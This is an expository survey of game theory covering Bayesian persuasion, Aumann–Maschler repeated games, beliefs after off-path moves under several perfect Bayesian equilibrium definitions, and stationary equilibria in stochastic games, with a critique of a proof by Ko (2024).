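π(s | t) = λₛ pₛ(t) / p(t)

when its type is t. For each type these probabilities add up to 1, because the posteriors average back to the prior. By Bayes' rule, the posterior after signal s is p(t) π(s | t) / λₛ, which is pₛ(t), as intended. Renault calls this the *splitting lemma*.

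In the entry game, suppose we want a posterior of 1/2 with probability 0.4 and a posterior of 0 with probability 0.6. By the formula, a strong incumbent sends the first signal with probability 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 1 and a weak one sends it with probability 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 1/4, which are the equilibrium probabilities of fighting.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) applies the same arithmetic to a prosecutor who wants a conviction. The prosecutor and the judge both think the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts if this probability reaches 1/2. A full investigation leads to a conviction 30 percent of the time, and without an investigation the judge never convicts. The prosecutor's best investigation always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. An incriminating result has probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7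 = 0.6 and raises the judge's probability of guilt to 0.3 / 0.6 = 1/2. The judge therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants, despite knowing that only 30 percent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to secure convictions.

### Aumann and Maschler's repeated games

Splitting comes from papers that Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns wrote between 1965 and 1968 as part of research on arms control negotiations. The papers are collected in Aumann's book *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*. In the basic model, two players with opposite interests play the same game repeatedly, and only player 1 knows which of several payoff tables applies. Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, explains the concern behind the model, which was that if the United States used its information, it would also reveal it, and this could be disastrous in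 the long run.

One of Renault's examples has two equally likely states, a and b. Player 1 chooses Top or Bottom and player 2 chooses a column. Player 2 pays player 1 the following amounts, without learning them during the game:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State a, Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **State a, Bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| **State b, Top** | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **State b, Bottom** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

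In a single round, player 1 should choose Top in state a and Bottom in state b, which gives player 1 an average payoff of 2 whichever column player 2 chooses. But this choice reveals the state, and from then on player 2 can limit player 1's payoff to 0 by choosing Middle in state a and Left in state b. If player 1 ignores its information instead, player 2 chooses Right, and player 1's average payoff is again 0.

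Player 1 does better over many rounds by partly revealing the state. It picks Top with probability 3/4 in state a and 1/4 in state b, then plays the chosen row forever. Seeing Top moves player 2's probability for state a from 1/2 to 3/4. At that belief, Top gives player 1 an average payoff of 3, 1 or 1 depending on the column, so player 1 gets at least 1. Seeing Bottom moves the probability to 1/4, and by symmetry player 1 again gets at least 1.

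Let u(p) be the most that player 1 can guarantee at prior p while ignoring its information. Here u is 0 at 1/2 and 1 at both 1/4 and 3/4. By splitting the prior, player 1 can guarantee any weighted average of the values of u at posteriors that average to p. The best such average is cav u(p), the value at p of the *concavification* of u, which is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. Aumann and Maschler proved that this is also the most player 1 can get in the long run. Their proof uses the limit on how far beliefs can move, which implies that the posterior eventually almost stops changing. Player 1 must then be acting almost as if it had no information, so its payoff per round is at most about u at that posterior.

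For a finite number of rounds, Renault gives a formula that treats the posterior as a new prior. If v_T(p) is player 1's average payoff per round in a game of T rounds with optimal play, then

v_{T+1}(p) = max min [G + T × Σ P(a) v_T(p(· | a))] / (T + 1),

where G is the expected payoff of the first round, a is player 1's first action, and player 1 maximizes over its type-dependent lotteries while player 2 minimizes. What player 1 gains now by using its information, it has to set against the value of the game that starts from each posterior.

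Player 2 can calculate these posteriors only if it knows player 1's strategy, which it cannot assume if it wants a guarantee against every possible strategy. Renault explains how player 2 can still hold player 1 to cav u(p), using a method of David Blackwell's. Player 2 tracks what the average payment would have been in each state and steers these averages below fixed limits, without forming a belief about the state.

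### Committing to a signal

Kamenica and Gentzkow cite Aumann and Maschler, and their own main result has the same form: the best a sender can achieve is the concavification of its expected payoff as a function of the receiver's belief. But they assume that the sender chooses the whole signal, with its probabilities in every state, and that the receiver then learns the true result, so the prosecutor in their example cannot hide or alter what the investigation finds.

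Without that assumption, a prosecutor who knows the truth could report either "incriminating" or "clear". The investigation would have returned "clear" for 4/7 of innocent defendants, but the prosecutor would rather report "incriminating" every time. The judge would expect this and disregard the report, so the probability of guilt would stay at 0.3 and the judge would never convict. Bayes' rule still allows posteriors of 0 and 1/2, but the prosecutor has no incentive to report in a way that produces them.

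A player who cannot commit must find each signal optimal when the time comes to send it. Forges states that, in equilibrium, if a type sends two signals with positive probability, both must give it the same expected payoff. In the entry game, the weak incumbent meets this condition because the second entrant tosses a coin after a fight. Suppose instead that the second entrant, being indifferent, always stayed out after a fight, just as Kamenica and Gentzkow's receiver breaks ties in the sender's favor. A weak incumbent would then get −1 + 2 = 1 from fighting and 0 from accommodating. If it had committed in advance to fight one time in four, the posterior after a fight would still be 1/2 and the second entrant would have no reason to enter. Without that commitment, it would always fight, the posterior would fall back to 1/5, and the second entrant would enter. The same split of the prior is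 therefore feasible with or without commitment, but without commitment it is an equilibrium only if the second entrant's response leaves the weak incumbent indifferent between fighting and accommodating.

Kamenica and Gentzkow attribute the similarity between the two models partly to the idea that Nash equilibrium implicitly allows commitment. Forges disputes this. Aumann and Maschler's player 1 is informed and must choose its own actions, and the incentive condition poses no difficulty there only because they analyze what player 1 can guarantee against a hostile opponent. When the two players' interests are not opposed, the condition shapes the whole set of equilibria. In the simplest equilibria that reveal information, which Aumann, Maschler and Stearns called *joint plans*, the informed player sends one signal and both players then play without revealing anything more.

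Other equilibria need several rounds of signals, with lotteries in between that neither player can rig. For example, each player picks 1 or 2 with equal probability, and what they do next depends on whether the numbers match. As long as one player randomizes evenly, the chance of a match is 1/2 whatever the other does. Sergiu Hart showed in 1985 that alternating signals and lotteries accounts for every equilibrium payoff of the infinitely repeated game with one informed player. A signal from the informed player changes the posterior but not the payoff that each of that player's types expects, while a lottery can change those payoffs but not the posterior.

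Some institutions do provide commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention that American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favors the accused, and that researchers must register a clinical trial before they enroll anyone. They also prove that a sender who can withhold results but cannot falsify them does as well as one with commitment, provided that the receiver knows which investigation took place. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) also lets the sender choose which experiments to disclose, with each disclosed result labeled by the experiment it came from. The sender can still do as well as with commitment if it can always run at least one experiment and the receiver can punish it with a sufficiently unwelcome response.

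A sender's concern for future credibility is an imperfect substitute for commitment. In *Persuasion for the Long-Run*, Best and Quigley (2016) study a sender who talks to a series of short-lived receivers. At the end of each period, everyone sees a noisy signal of what the sender knew. They find that the sender can match the best payoff under commitment only if the strategy that achieves it is what they call honest.

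## What do players believe after a move that was not supposed to happen?

An *off-path history* is one that has probability zero if everyone follows the equilibrium strategies. Applying Bayes' rule after such a history would mean dividing zero by zero, so any belief is compatible with the rule. These histories still matter because a player considers what would happen if it did something else before following its strategy.

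A common prior specifies how likely each type was before the unexpected move, but according to the strategies no type would have made that move. Two observers with the same prior and the same knowledge of the strategies can therefore see the move and reach different beliefs. The next stage then has no common prior unless the definition of equilibrium includes a condition that supplies one.

### The entry game with an incumbent who is probably strong

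Take the two-stage entry game with the same payoffs, but let the incumbent be strong with probability 0.6. At that belief, entering a one-stage game is worth 1/2 − 0.6 = −0.1. Consider these strategies:

- The first entrant stays out.
- If it enters anyway, both types of incumbent fight it.
- The second entrant enters if the incumbent accommodated the first, and otherwise stays out.
- If the second entrant enters, a strong incumbent fights and a weak one accommodates.

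The first entrant does not know the incumbent's type, so if it unexpectedly enters, its entry reveals nothing about that type, and the belief stays at 0.6. Both types then fight, so a fight reveals nothing either, and the second entrant stays out. A weak incumbent gets −1 + 2 = 1 by fighting, and a strong one gets 0 + 2 = 2.

Accommodation has probability zero, so everything depends on what the second entrant would make of it:

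| Second entrant's belief that the incumbent is strong, after accommodation | Second entrant's choice | Weak incumbent gets by accommodating | Weak incumbent gets by fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Enters | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 |
| Above 1/2 | Stays out | 0 + 2 = 2 | 1 |

The equilibrium holds if the second entrant takes accommodation as a sign of weakness. It fails if the second entrant takes it as a sign of strength, because the weak incumbent then prefers to accommodate. It also fails if the second entrant draws no conclusion and keeps its belief at 0.6.

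Bayes' rule allows all of these beliefs, but the payoffs support the first. By accommodating, a strong incumbent can get at most −1 + 2 = 1, which is less than the 2 it gets by fighting. A weak one might get 2 instead of 1, so only a weak incumbent could gain from the surprise.

The game has another equilibrium, in which the first entrant enters and both types of incumbent accommodate it. The second entrant stays out after accommodation but would enter after a fight, because it would take fighting as a sign that the incumbent is weak. A strong incumbent then gets 1 by accommodating and 0 by fighting, and a weak one gets 2 by accommodating and −1 by fighting. So beliefs about moves that never happen can determine whether the first entrant enters.

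The belief that supports this equilibrium is odd, because a weak incumbent could get at most 1 by fighting, while a strong one might raise its payoff from 1 to 2. In 1987 In-Koo Cho and David Kreps turned this reasoning into a general test, the *intuitive criterion*. Under this test, observers disregard any type that could not gain from the unexpected move however they reacted. The equilibrium with accommodation fails the test, and the one with fighting passes.

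Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito (2026), in *Sequential Games*, reason in a similar way without assuming that the players know which equilibrium they are in. In one of their examples, player 1 can secure a payoff of 1 by choosing Up. Down gives one type of player 1 a payoff of 0 but may give the other type a payoff of 2. If player 2 keeps believing that player 1 is rational for as long as the evidence permits, it will attribute Down to the second type. If player 2 believed in player 1's rationality only at the start and expected Up, it may believe anything after Down.

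This principle is not enough to settle the entry game. A strong incumbent could rationally accommodate if it expected the second entrant to enter after a fight and stay out after accommodation. To exclude that expectation, we have to assume the incumbent knows the second entrant's equilibrium strategy.

### Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions

Arguments from payoffs make some beliefs more plausible than others, but they often leave several possible. A common prior for the next stage requires something else, namely that the players' beliefs fit together. Fudenberg and Tirole (1991), in *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium*, gave the best-known conditions for this. They considered games with finitely many stages, types and actions, in which nature draws the types independently at the start and everyone sees all the actions. Their conditions apply after every history, including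 off-path ones:

1. Beliefs about different players' types remain independent.
2. All the other players share one belief about any given player's type.
3. The belief about a player after a stage depends only on the earlier history and on that player's own action. Nobody can signal what they do not know.
4. Bayes' rule applies to that belief whenever it gives positive probability to some type that would have taken the action.

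If no such type exists, the theorist may choose any new belief about the player who moved, but must give the same one to everybody. Write μⱼ(tⱼ | h) for the shared belief about player j after history h. The next stage then has the common prior

p(t | h) = μ₁(t₁ | h) × ⋯ × μₙ(tₙ | h).

In the entry game, the third condition keeps the belief at 0.6 after the first entrant's surprising entry. Without it, the second entrant might take the entry as evidence of weakness and lower its belief to, say, 0.1. If both types still fought, the belief would stay at 0.1 and the second entrant would come in, so a weak incumbent would no longer be willing to fight every time. By the calculation used for the prior of 1/5, the weak incumbent would fight with probability 1/9. The first entrant, who knows only the prior, would still hold a belief of 0.6, so the two entrants would disagree about the incumbent before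 it had done anything.

The fourth condition requires players to resume updating by Bayes' rule after an unexpected move. Suppose that after an unexpected accommodation, the belief that the incumbent is strong is 0.2, and the second entrant comes in. Only a strong incumbent fights in the last stage, so by Bayes' rule a fight raises the belief to 1, even though this whole history has probability zero. If the belief had dropped to 0 after the accommodation, a later fight would also be unexpected, and the theorist would again have to choose a belief.

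### Definitions that allow disagreement

*Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium* requires much less. Each player must choose optimally given some belief, and beliefs must follow Bayes' rule on the equilibrium path. Beliefs off the path are unrestricted, so two players who see the same unexpected move may draw different conclusions from it.

Such disagreement can create new equilibrium outcomes. Suppose a firm is strong or weak with equal probability and can either launch a product or do nothing. Doing nothing gives it a payoff of 0. A launch gives it 3, minus 2 if a competitor attacks and minus another 2 if a regulator investigates. The competitor attacks if it thinks the firm is strong with probability below 0.4, and the regulator investigates if it thinks this probability is above 0.6. If they hold the same belief, at most one of them acts, so a launch gives the firm at least 1 and both types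 launch. But suppose that after a launch the competitor would put the probability at 0.2 and the regulator would put it at 0.8. Both would then act and a launch would give the firm −1, so neither type would launch and the disagreement would never be revealed.

Merotto and Wolitzky (2026) note in *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* that the weak definition excludes little more than Nash equilibrium does. Battigalli (2026) proposes a stricter minimum in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*. After a surprise, players must return to Bayes' rule as soon as it applies again, and their own actions must not change their beliefs about the other players.

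An example from *Sequential Games* shows why the last requirement is needed. After a surprise, player 2 can take a safe payoff of 1 or continue and guess player 1's type, getting 2 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose player 2 gives one of the two types probability 0.3 now, but would give it 0.8 after continuing. Under its present belief, continuing and guessing the other type is worth 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. But player 2 foresees that continuing would change its belief and lead it to guess the first type. It now values that guess at only 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so it takes the safe payoff of 1.

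Battigalli's minimum requires each player's beliefs to be coherent, but it doesn't require players to agree. If players 2 and 3 see player 1 move down when neither of his types was expected to, they can disagree about which type he is, even with a common prior. Battigalli treats "common information, common beliefs" as a separate requirement that a theorist may add. Theorists have added different requirements, often without stating them clearly, and he concludes that "there is no universally accepted notion of PBE" (perfect Bayesian equilibrium).

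### Beliefs derived from small mistakes

Kreps and Wilson's *sequential equilibrium*, also from 1982, obtains agreement in a different way. The construction, as Manea (2010) describes it in *14.126 Game Theory*, replaces the equilibrium strategies with nearby ones that give every action positive probability. Every history can then occur, so Bayes' rule determines all the beliefs. The nearby strategies are then made to approach the equilibrium. Beliefs are *consistent* if they are the limit of the beliefs along some such sequence.

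In the entry game with the prior of 0.6, let the first entrant come in by mistake with probability δ. It does not know the incumbent's type, so δ is the same for both types, and the belief after entry is

0.6δ / (0.6δ + 0.4δ) = 0.6.

Fudenberg and Tirole's third condition follows automatically. Now let a strong incumbent accommodate by mistake with probability αε and a weak one with probability βε. After accommodation, the probability that the incumbent is strong is

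0.6αε / (0.6αε + 0.4βε) = 0.6α / (0.6α + 0.4β),

however small ε is. If the two types are equally prone to mistakes, this is 0.6, the second entrant stays out, and the equilibrium with fighting fails. If the weak type is more than one and a half times as prone to accommodate, the belief is below 1/2 and the equilibrium holds.

Since the theorist may choose α and β, consistency permits any belief from 0 to 1 after accommodation. It even permits the odd belief that a fight is a sign of weakness. But it requires all observers to use the same values of α and β. They share a prior and a sequence of strategies, so their public posterior is the same at every step and in the limit.

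Every finite game has a sequential equilibrium, so requiring this kind of agreement never leaves a finite game without a solution. But the construction can be hard to carry out, and the original definition does not apply to games with infinitely many actions.

### Watson's plain consistency

*Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (Watson, 2025) defines a condition, *plain consistency*, that does not use sequences of mistakes. Suppose a player believes that two parts of the other players' strategies are independent. The player then learns one fact about each part, and only one of these facts is a surprise. Plain consistency requires the player to update beliefs about the part without the surprise by Bayes' rule and to continue to treat the two parts as independent.

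In the entry game, one part is the first entrant's choice, and the other is the incumbent's strategy together with nature's draw of the incumbent's type. When the first entrant comes in, the surprise is only in the first part, so the belief about the incumbent stays at 0.6.

Watson applies this to persuasion, where a sender designs an experiment without knowing the state. The state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Action 0 gives the receiver 0, and action 1 gives the receiver 1 in state 1 and −2 in state 0. The sender always wants action 1. The sender's best experiment produces the report "1" always in state 1 and half the time in state 0, so the receiver's belief in state 1 after this report is 2/3. This belief is just high enough for the receiver to choose action 1, which happens three quarters of the time.

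There is also a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which the sender reveals the state completely and the receiver takes action 1 only half the time. If the sender chose the better experiment and it produced the result "1", the receiver would conclude that the state was 0. The sender's choice would then signal something the sender did not know, which plain consistency rules out. The usual solution of persuasion games, including Kamenica and Gentzkow's, depends on a condition like this, and Watson observes that papers often leave it unstated.

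Plain consistency governs how each player's beliefs change from one of its decisions to the next, but it lets different players interpret the same information differently. In the product launch example, the launch is a surprise about the firm itself, so the competitor can keep its belief of 0.2 and the regulator its belief of 0.8. Watson also describes a stronger version of consistency that brings the players' beliefs closer together.

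### Does rationality require agreement?

The competitor and the regulator each follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies and choose the best reply to their beliefs. After a launch, they would be willing to bet against each other on the firm's type, which is usually a sign that players lack a common prior. But beforehand both give a launch probability zero, so neither expects to gain from a bet that pays only after one. They can therefore share a common prior at the start and still disagree after a launch.

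Someone who accepts Aumann's argument for common priors can extend it to surprises, since the two observers have had the same information throughout and so have no grounds to differ. Manea mentions another defence, which is that equilibrium analysis already assumes that the players agree about one another's strategies, and agreement about deviations is a similar assumption. He also gives the opposing view, which questions why different players should have the same theory about something that was never meant to happen. Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito describe the beliefs that players form after a complete surprise as "brand new", because the rules of conditional probability do not connect them to earlier beliefs.

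Manea explains why agreement fits well with equilibrium, but does not show that a player who disagrees has made a mistake. The extension of Aumann's argument would show this, but only to people who already think that a body of evidence supports a single belief, and a move that no type was expected to make is weak evidence for anything. Agreement after a surprise is therefore better regarded as a convention of the model than as a requirement of rationality, although this convention decides whether the firm launches its product.

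Battigalli (1996), in *Strategic Independence and Perfect Bayesian Equilibria*, showed that Fudenberg and Tirole's extension of their conditions to general games is weaker than Kreps and Wilson's consistency, although they had claimed the two were equivalent. In games with stages where everyone can tell who deviated and at which decision, the difference never affects the outcome if the players share their off-path beliefs. It can affect the outcome if shared beliefs aren't required, as in his three-player game where the weaker conditions support an outcome that the stronger ones exclude.

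Players could also agree with one another but doubt that deviations are independent. In Merotto and Wolitzky's example, firms A and B decide at the same time whether to invest. Firm C sees only B's choice before making its own. A firm that invests earns the total number of firms investing minus 3/2. In equilibrium all three invest. If C sees that B has not invested, sequential equilibrium requires C to keep believing that A has, so C expects 2 − 3/2 = 1/2 from investing and invests. But C might suspect that a shock has hit both firms. If A has not invested either, C would get 1 − 3/2 = −1/2 from investing.

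Merotto and Wolitzky allow this suspicion. Their definition requires only that all players use one *conditional probability system*, which gives probabilities conditional on every event, including events of probability zero, and links them by the rule

P(A | C) = P(A | B) P(B | C)

whenever A is part of B and B is part of C. They prove that this amounts to a shared, ordered list of theories about how people play. When the evidence contradicts one theory, everyone moves on to the next. The players in effect have a common prior for each possible surprise, as well as one for the start of the game.

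The definitions differ in the entry game with the prior of 0.6 as follows:

| Definition | Belief about the incumbent after the first entrant's surprising entry | Two observers of a surprising accommodation |
|---|---|---|
| Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium | Any | May disagree |
| Watson | 0.6 | May disagree |
| Merotto and Wolitzky | Any, but shared | Must agree |
| Fudenberg and Tirole | 0.6 | Must agree |
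| Kreps and Wilson | 0.6 | Must agree |

### Surprises when types are correlated

Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions assume independent types, and applying them unchanged to correlated types can destroy the common prior they are meant to secure. In the earlier game, each match of types has probability 0.4 and each mismatch 0.1. Player 2's odds that player 1 has type H are 4 if player 2 has type H and 1/4 if it has type L, a ratio of 16. Player 1 then makes a move X that neither of its types was expected to make. If all observers must share one belief about player 1, both types of player 2 must hold the same odds, for example even odds, so player 2's odds ratio becomes 1. Player 1 has learned nothing from its own move, so its odds ratio for player 2's type is still 16. No common prior exists, because it would require the two ratios to be equal.

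With correlated types, the observers should agree on the relative likelihood that each type would make the move. If everyone thinks type H was k times as likely as type L to choose X, the two types of player 2 now have odds of 4k and k/4 on H. The ratio of these odds is still 16, so their beliefs remain consistent with a common prior. Kreps and Wilson's construction always has this property, because the probability of a mistake depends only on the type of the player who makes it. Battigalli's definition lets a player's beliefs depend on its own type, so it allows this agreement but does not require it.

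The rule that players cannot signal what they do not know also needs a new form when types are correlated. With k = 3, the public probability that player 2 has type H rises from 0.5 to 0.65 after player 1's unexpected move, although player 2 has done nothing. This is legitimate because player 1's type is evidence about player 2's. The move must not change the probability of player 2's type given player 1's type, such as the 0.8 probability that player 2 has type H if player 1 does.

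Finally, suppose everyone takes X as proof that player 1 has type H. If player 1 has type L, the new common prior gives its true type probability zero, and player 1 has to use its old belief that player 2 has type H with probability 0.2. Because the types are correlated, type H of player 1 does not share that belief, so the theorist has to carry it into the next stage separately from the prior.

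## What if types change over time and are revealed after each stage?

So far, nature has drawn each player's type only once, but many types change. A firm's costs, for example, change with wages and the price of materials. If nature drew new types independently at every stage, the past would not help players predict them, and every stage would start from the same prior. But costs tend to change slowly, so this year's cost is evidence about next year's. Game theorists usually model this with a *Markov process*, in which the probabilities of the next types depend only on the current types and, in some models, on the current actions.

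Suppose an incumbent is either strong or weak, and its type stays the same from one stage to the next with probability 0.9. If b is the public posterior probability that it was strong in the last stage, the prior probability that it is strong in the next one is

0.9b + 0.1(1 − b) = 0.1 + 0.8b.

As long as the type stays hidden, b depends on all of the incumbent's past responses, because each stage's prior depends on the previous prior and the response that followed it. With two possible responses per stage, there are 1,024 possible histories after ten stages, and each could lead to a different prior. If the players' types are correlated, each player's private record of its own past types is also evidence about the others' current types.

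In *Stationary Bayesian–Markov Equilibria in Bayesian Stochastic Games with Periodic Revelation*, Ko (2024) shortens this history by assuming that all types and actions become public at the end of each stage. One application is to firms that must publish their accounts, such as American companies that file an annual Form 10-K.

### A prior that does not depend on strategies

Each stage of Ko's game runs as follows:

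1. Everyone knows the types and actions of the previous stage.
2. Nature draws new types, with probabilities that depend on those previous types and actions. Each player sees only its own new type.
3. The players choose their actions simultaneously.
4. The new types and actions become public, the players receive their payoffs, and the next stage begins.

If the previous stage had types t̂ and actions â, the new types are t with probability τ(t | t̂, â). The *transition rule* τ is common knowledge, so once t̂ and â are public, τ(· | t̂, â) is the common prior of the new stage. Player i then forms its interim belief as usual, by conditioning this prior on its own new type.

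Players don't need to know each other's strategies to calculate the next stage's prior. An entrant needs to know how often weak incumbents fight only if it has to infer the incumbent's type from a fight, and here it sees the type. The transition rule also gives a prior after every list of actions, including those that no type was expected to choose, so no separate assumption is needed about what an unexpected move reveals.

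Revelation also removes the incentive to build a reputation. Suppose that in the entry game with two entrants, the incumbent is strong with probability 1/5 in the first stage and its type persists with probability 0.9. If the incumbent is revealed to have been strong, the second entrant's prior that it is still strong is 0.9, so entering is worth 1/2 − 0.9 = −0.4 and the entrant stays out. If the incumbent was weak, the prior that it is now strong is 0.1 and entering is worth 0.4. The incumbent's response to the first entrant doesn't affect either prior, so a weak incumbent has no reason to fight. A strong incumbent fights and gets 0 + 2 = 2, compared with 1 when its type was permanent and hidden.

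### Stationary equilibrium

The game has no last stage, and each player discounts future payoffs by a factor δ between 0 and 1. A *stationary* strategy depends on the revealed types and actions of the previous stage and on the player's own current type, but not on the date or anything earlier. If the players use such strategies, the expected payoff of type tᵢ satisfies

Vᵢ(t̂, â, tᵢ) = E[(1 − δ) uᵢ(a, t) + δ Vᵢ(t, a, tᵢ⁺)].

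The expectation is over the other players' current types, everyone's actions, and player i's next type tᵢ⁺, which the transition rule generates from t and a. The current types and actions appear inside the second V because they become the next stage's revealed past. The strategies form a *stationary Bayesian–Markov equilibrium* if no type can raise this expected payoff by choosing another action, whatever the revealed past.

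In Ko's example, two firms choose quantities q₁ and q₂ and sell at the price α − q₁ − q₂. Firm i's type is its cost per unit, cᵢ, and its profit is (α − q₁ − q₂ − cᵢ)qᵢ. The previous costs and quantities determine the joint distribution of the new costs. In one case, α is 3.5, the previous costs were 2 and 1, and the previous quantities were 7/6 and 1/6. Each firm then expects its rival's new cost to be about 1.64. When a firm chooses its quantity, it considers the effect on next period's costs as well as on its current profit.

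A simpler version shows how the revealed past affects behavior. Let α be 8, let each firm's cost be 1 or 3, and let each cost persist with probability 0.9, independently of the other firm's cost and of the quantities. Suppose the latest accounts show that firm 1 had cost 1 and firm 2 had cost 3. Their expected costs are now 1.2 and 2.8. A firm's best quantity is half of what remains after subtracting its cost and its rival's expected quantity from 8. Solving for both firms gives expected quantities of 2.8 and 1.2, and the following strategies:

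| | Current cost 1 | Current cost 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1, which had cost 1** | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| **Firm 2, which had cost 3** | 2.1 | 1.1 |

If both firms now have cost 1, firm 1 still produces more, because its rival expects it to have low costs and so produces less. Playing this way after every set of accounts is a stationary equilibrium, though there may be other equilibria in which the firms react to each other's past quantities.

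### Longer delays

Suppose a type has two possible values and keeps its current value from one stage to the next with probability 0.9. If the type became public one stage ago, the prior probability that it has the same value now is 0.9. If it became public two stages ago, it may have stayed the same twice or changed twice, so the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After three stages the probability is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756, and with more stages it approaches 0.5. These figures leave out anything the players infer from actions in the meantime.

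If types are disclosed every three stages, the prior probability that a type still equals its last disclosed value goes from 0.9 to 0.82 to 0.756 and then starts again, so strategies have to depend on the position in this cycle. If instead each stage's types become public three stages later, the probability is always 0.756. Ko's extension to *K-periodic revelation* uses a constant delay of K stages, like the five-year delay before the Federal Reserve publishes transcripts of its policy meetings. A player's type then includes all of its own basic types that are still secret, as well as its own recent actions and payoffs. With two basic types and a delay of three stages, there are eight possible sequences of secret types, however long the game lasts.

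But if types are revealed after a longer delay, the prior depends on strategies again. Suppose the last disclosure showed that an incumbent was strong two stages ago, and everyone has since seen it fight an entrant. If weak incumbents always fight, the fight is uninformative, and the prior probability that the incumbent is strong in the next stage is 0.82. If they fight one time in four, the fight raises the probability that the incumbent was strong in that stage from 0.9 to about 0.97, and the prior for the next stage is about 0.88. If they never fight, the prior for the next stage is 0.9.

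Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues (2012), in *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, find the same boundary in finite games. When the players share all their observations and actions after one stage, the beliefs based on shared information do not depend on past strategies. One can then work backwards from the last stage, solving a one-stage Bayesian game at each step. This generally fails with longer delays, though there are exceptions, such as when only one player's actions affect the state and only the other player's observations arrive late.

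In Ko's extension, players do not see one another's recent actions, but those actions can still affect current types and the payoffs that players have observed. The distribution over secret histories therefore depends on how everyone has been playing. Ko assumes that a common prior, conditional on the last disclosure, generates the beliefs, and leaves the formal proof to a supplement. That prior is part of the description of the game when the delay is one stage, but with a longer delay one generally has to find it together with the equilibrium.

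### Existence and the need for convexity

With finitely many types and actions and a delay of one stage, a stationary equilibrium always exists. The game can be recast as a *stochastic game*, in which everyone sees the current state and the actions influence the next one. The state is the revealed past (t̂, â), and each player's action is a plan that assigns an action to each of their types. Nobody has private information left when a stage ends, so the state contains everything relevant to the future. There are finitely many states and plans, and He and Sun (2013, revised 2017) recount in *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* that early papers proved existence for stochastic games of this kind.

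Ko's theorem concerns types drawn from a continuum, where the usual proof that a stochastic game has an equilibrium can fail. That proof starts with a guess about the players' continuation values, which are the payoffs they expect from the rest of the game in each state. Adding these to the current payoffs turns each state into a one-stage game, whose equilibrium payoffs become the new continuation values. The proof then uses a fixed-point theorem to find continuation values that this process leaves unchanged. The fixed-point theorem requires the set of possible values to be convex, and the set of equilibrium payoffs need not be.

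In a simple example, two players each choose Left or Right. They get 1 each if both choose Left, 2 each if both choose Right, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing Left is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing Right. In a third equilibrium, each player independently chooses Left with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 2/3. No equilibrium gives each player an expected payoff of 1.5. The players could get that average if they both saw a fair coin toss first and chose Left after heads and Right after tails. Andrzej Nowak and T. E. S. Raghavan used such public signals in 1992 to prove that stationary *correlated* equilibria exist.

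Levy and McLennan (2015) proved in *Corrigendum to "Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium"* that a stationary equilibrium may not exist without public signals. Their game has eight players with two or three actions each, and everyone sees the state, a number t between 0 and 1. After each stage, the game either draws a new state uniformly between t and 1, with probability at most 1/16, or moves to state 1, where all payoffs are zero forever.

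The proof uses the equilibrium payoffs of two players, C and D. Let W(t) be the pair of these payoffs, each summed over all states above t and discounted. No states lie above t = 1, so W(1) is (0, 0). C and D never both have a payoff of zero below t = 1, so W cannot be zero everywhere. Their choices depend on W, and two other players, E and F, react to those choices. An erratic function in the payoffs, which can be a path of Brownian motion, gives E and F a single best reply at almost every state where W is not zero. Their replies lead to payoffs for C and D that push W further from (0, 0) as t rises. Once W has left (0, 0), it therefore cannot return, which contradicts W(1) being (0, 0). This contradiction holds for every positive discount factor. Levy devised this example after McLennan found an error in one that Levy had published in 2013.

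Some restriction on the game is therefore necessary. John Duggan proved existence in 2012 for games whose state includes a noise component that past states and actions do not affect. Wei He and Yeneng Sun allow the distribution of this noise to depend on discrete features of the past, such as whether a firm entered or left the market. Their general condition requires the density of the next state to be a sum of finitely many products. In each product, one factor depends on the past but uses only coarse information about the next state, and the other factor does not depend on the past.

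### Can hidden types supply the convexity?

Ko's proof relies on private information instead of public signals or noise. Its argument has four steps:

1. Fix the continuation values. Each revealed past then defines a one-stage Bayesian game, which has an equilibrium by Balder's theorem.
2. For each list of current types, collect the payoffs that player i can get in the equilibria of that game. Average these payoffs over the types player i cannot see. Since no single type has positive probability, the averages form a convex set.
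3. Use these averages as new continuation values, and apply a fixed-point theorem to find values that reproduce themselves.
4. For each revealed past and each list of current types, choose equilibrium actions that yield those values.

The second step produces a convex set because it can use different equilibria for different hidden types. In a version of the Left–Right game with types, each player privately sees an independent random number between 0 and 1 that does not affect payoffs. The averaging can use the Left equilibrium when player 2's number is below 1/2 and the Right equilibrium when it is above, which gives player 1 an average payoff of 1.5. But player 1 would have to choose Left against half of player 2's types and Right against the other half without seeing player 2's number. The game's actual equilibria still give payoffs of 2/3, 1 or 2, because every type of player 1 faces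 the same overall probability that player 2 chooses Left.

The problem reappears in the last step, where Ko selects a function from the revealed past and all the current types to everyone's actions, and calls it the equilibrium. Of the current types, a player's strategy may depend only on their own, but nothing in the selection ensures this. The hidden types therefore do not substitute for a public coin toss, which works because both players see it.

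Lemma 2 of the paper has a related flaw. It is meant to show that equilibrium actions vary measurably with the revealed past and the types, by comparing each player's payoff with the best payoff available. Since the player does not know the others' types, they have to choose one action and accept its average payoff, so the best payoff available is the maximum of these averages. Ko instead takes the average of the maximum payoffs, as if the player could choose a separate action for each list of hidden types.

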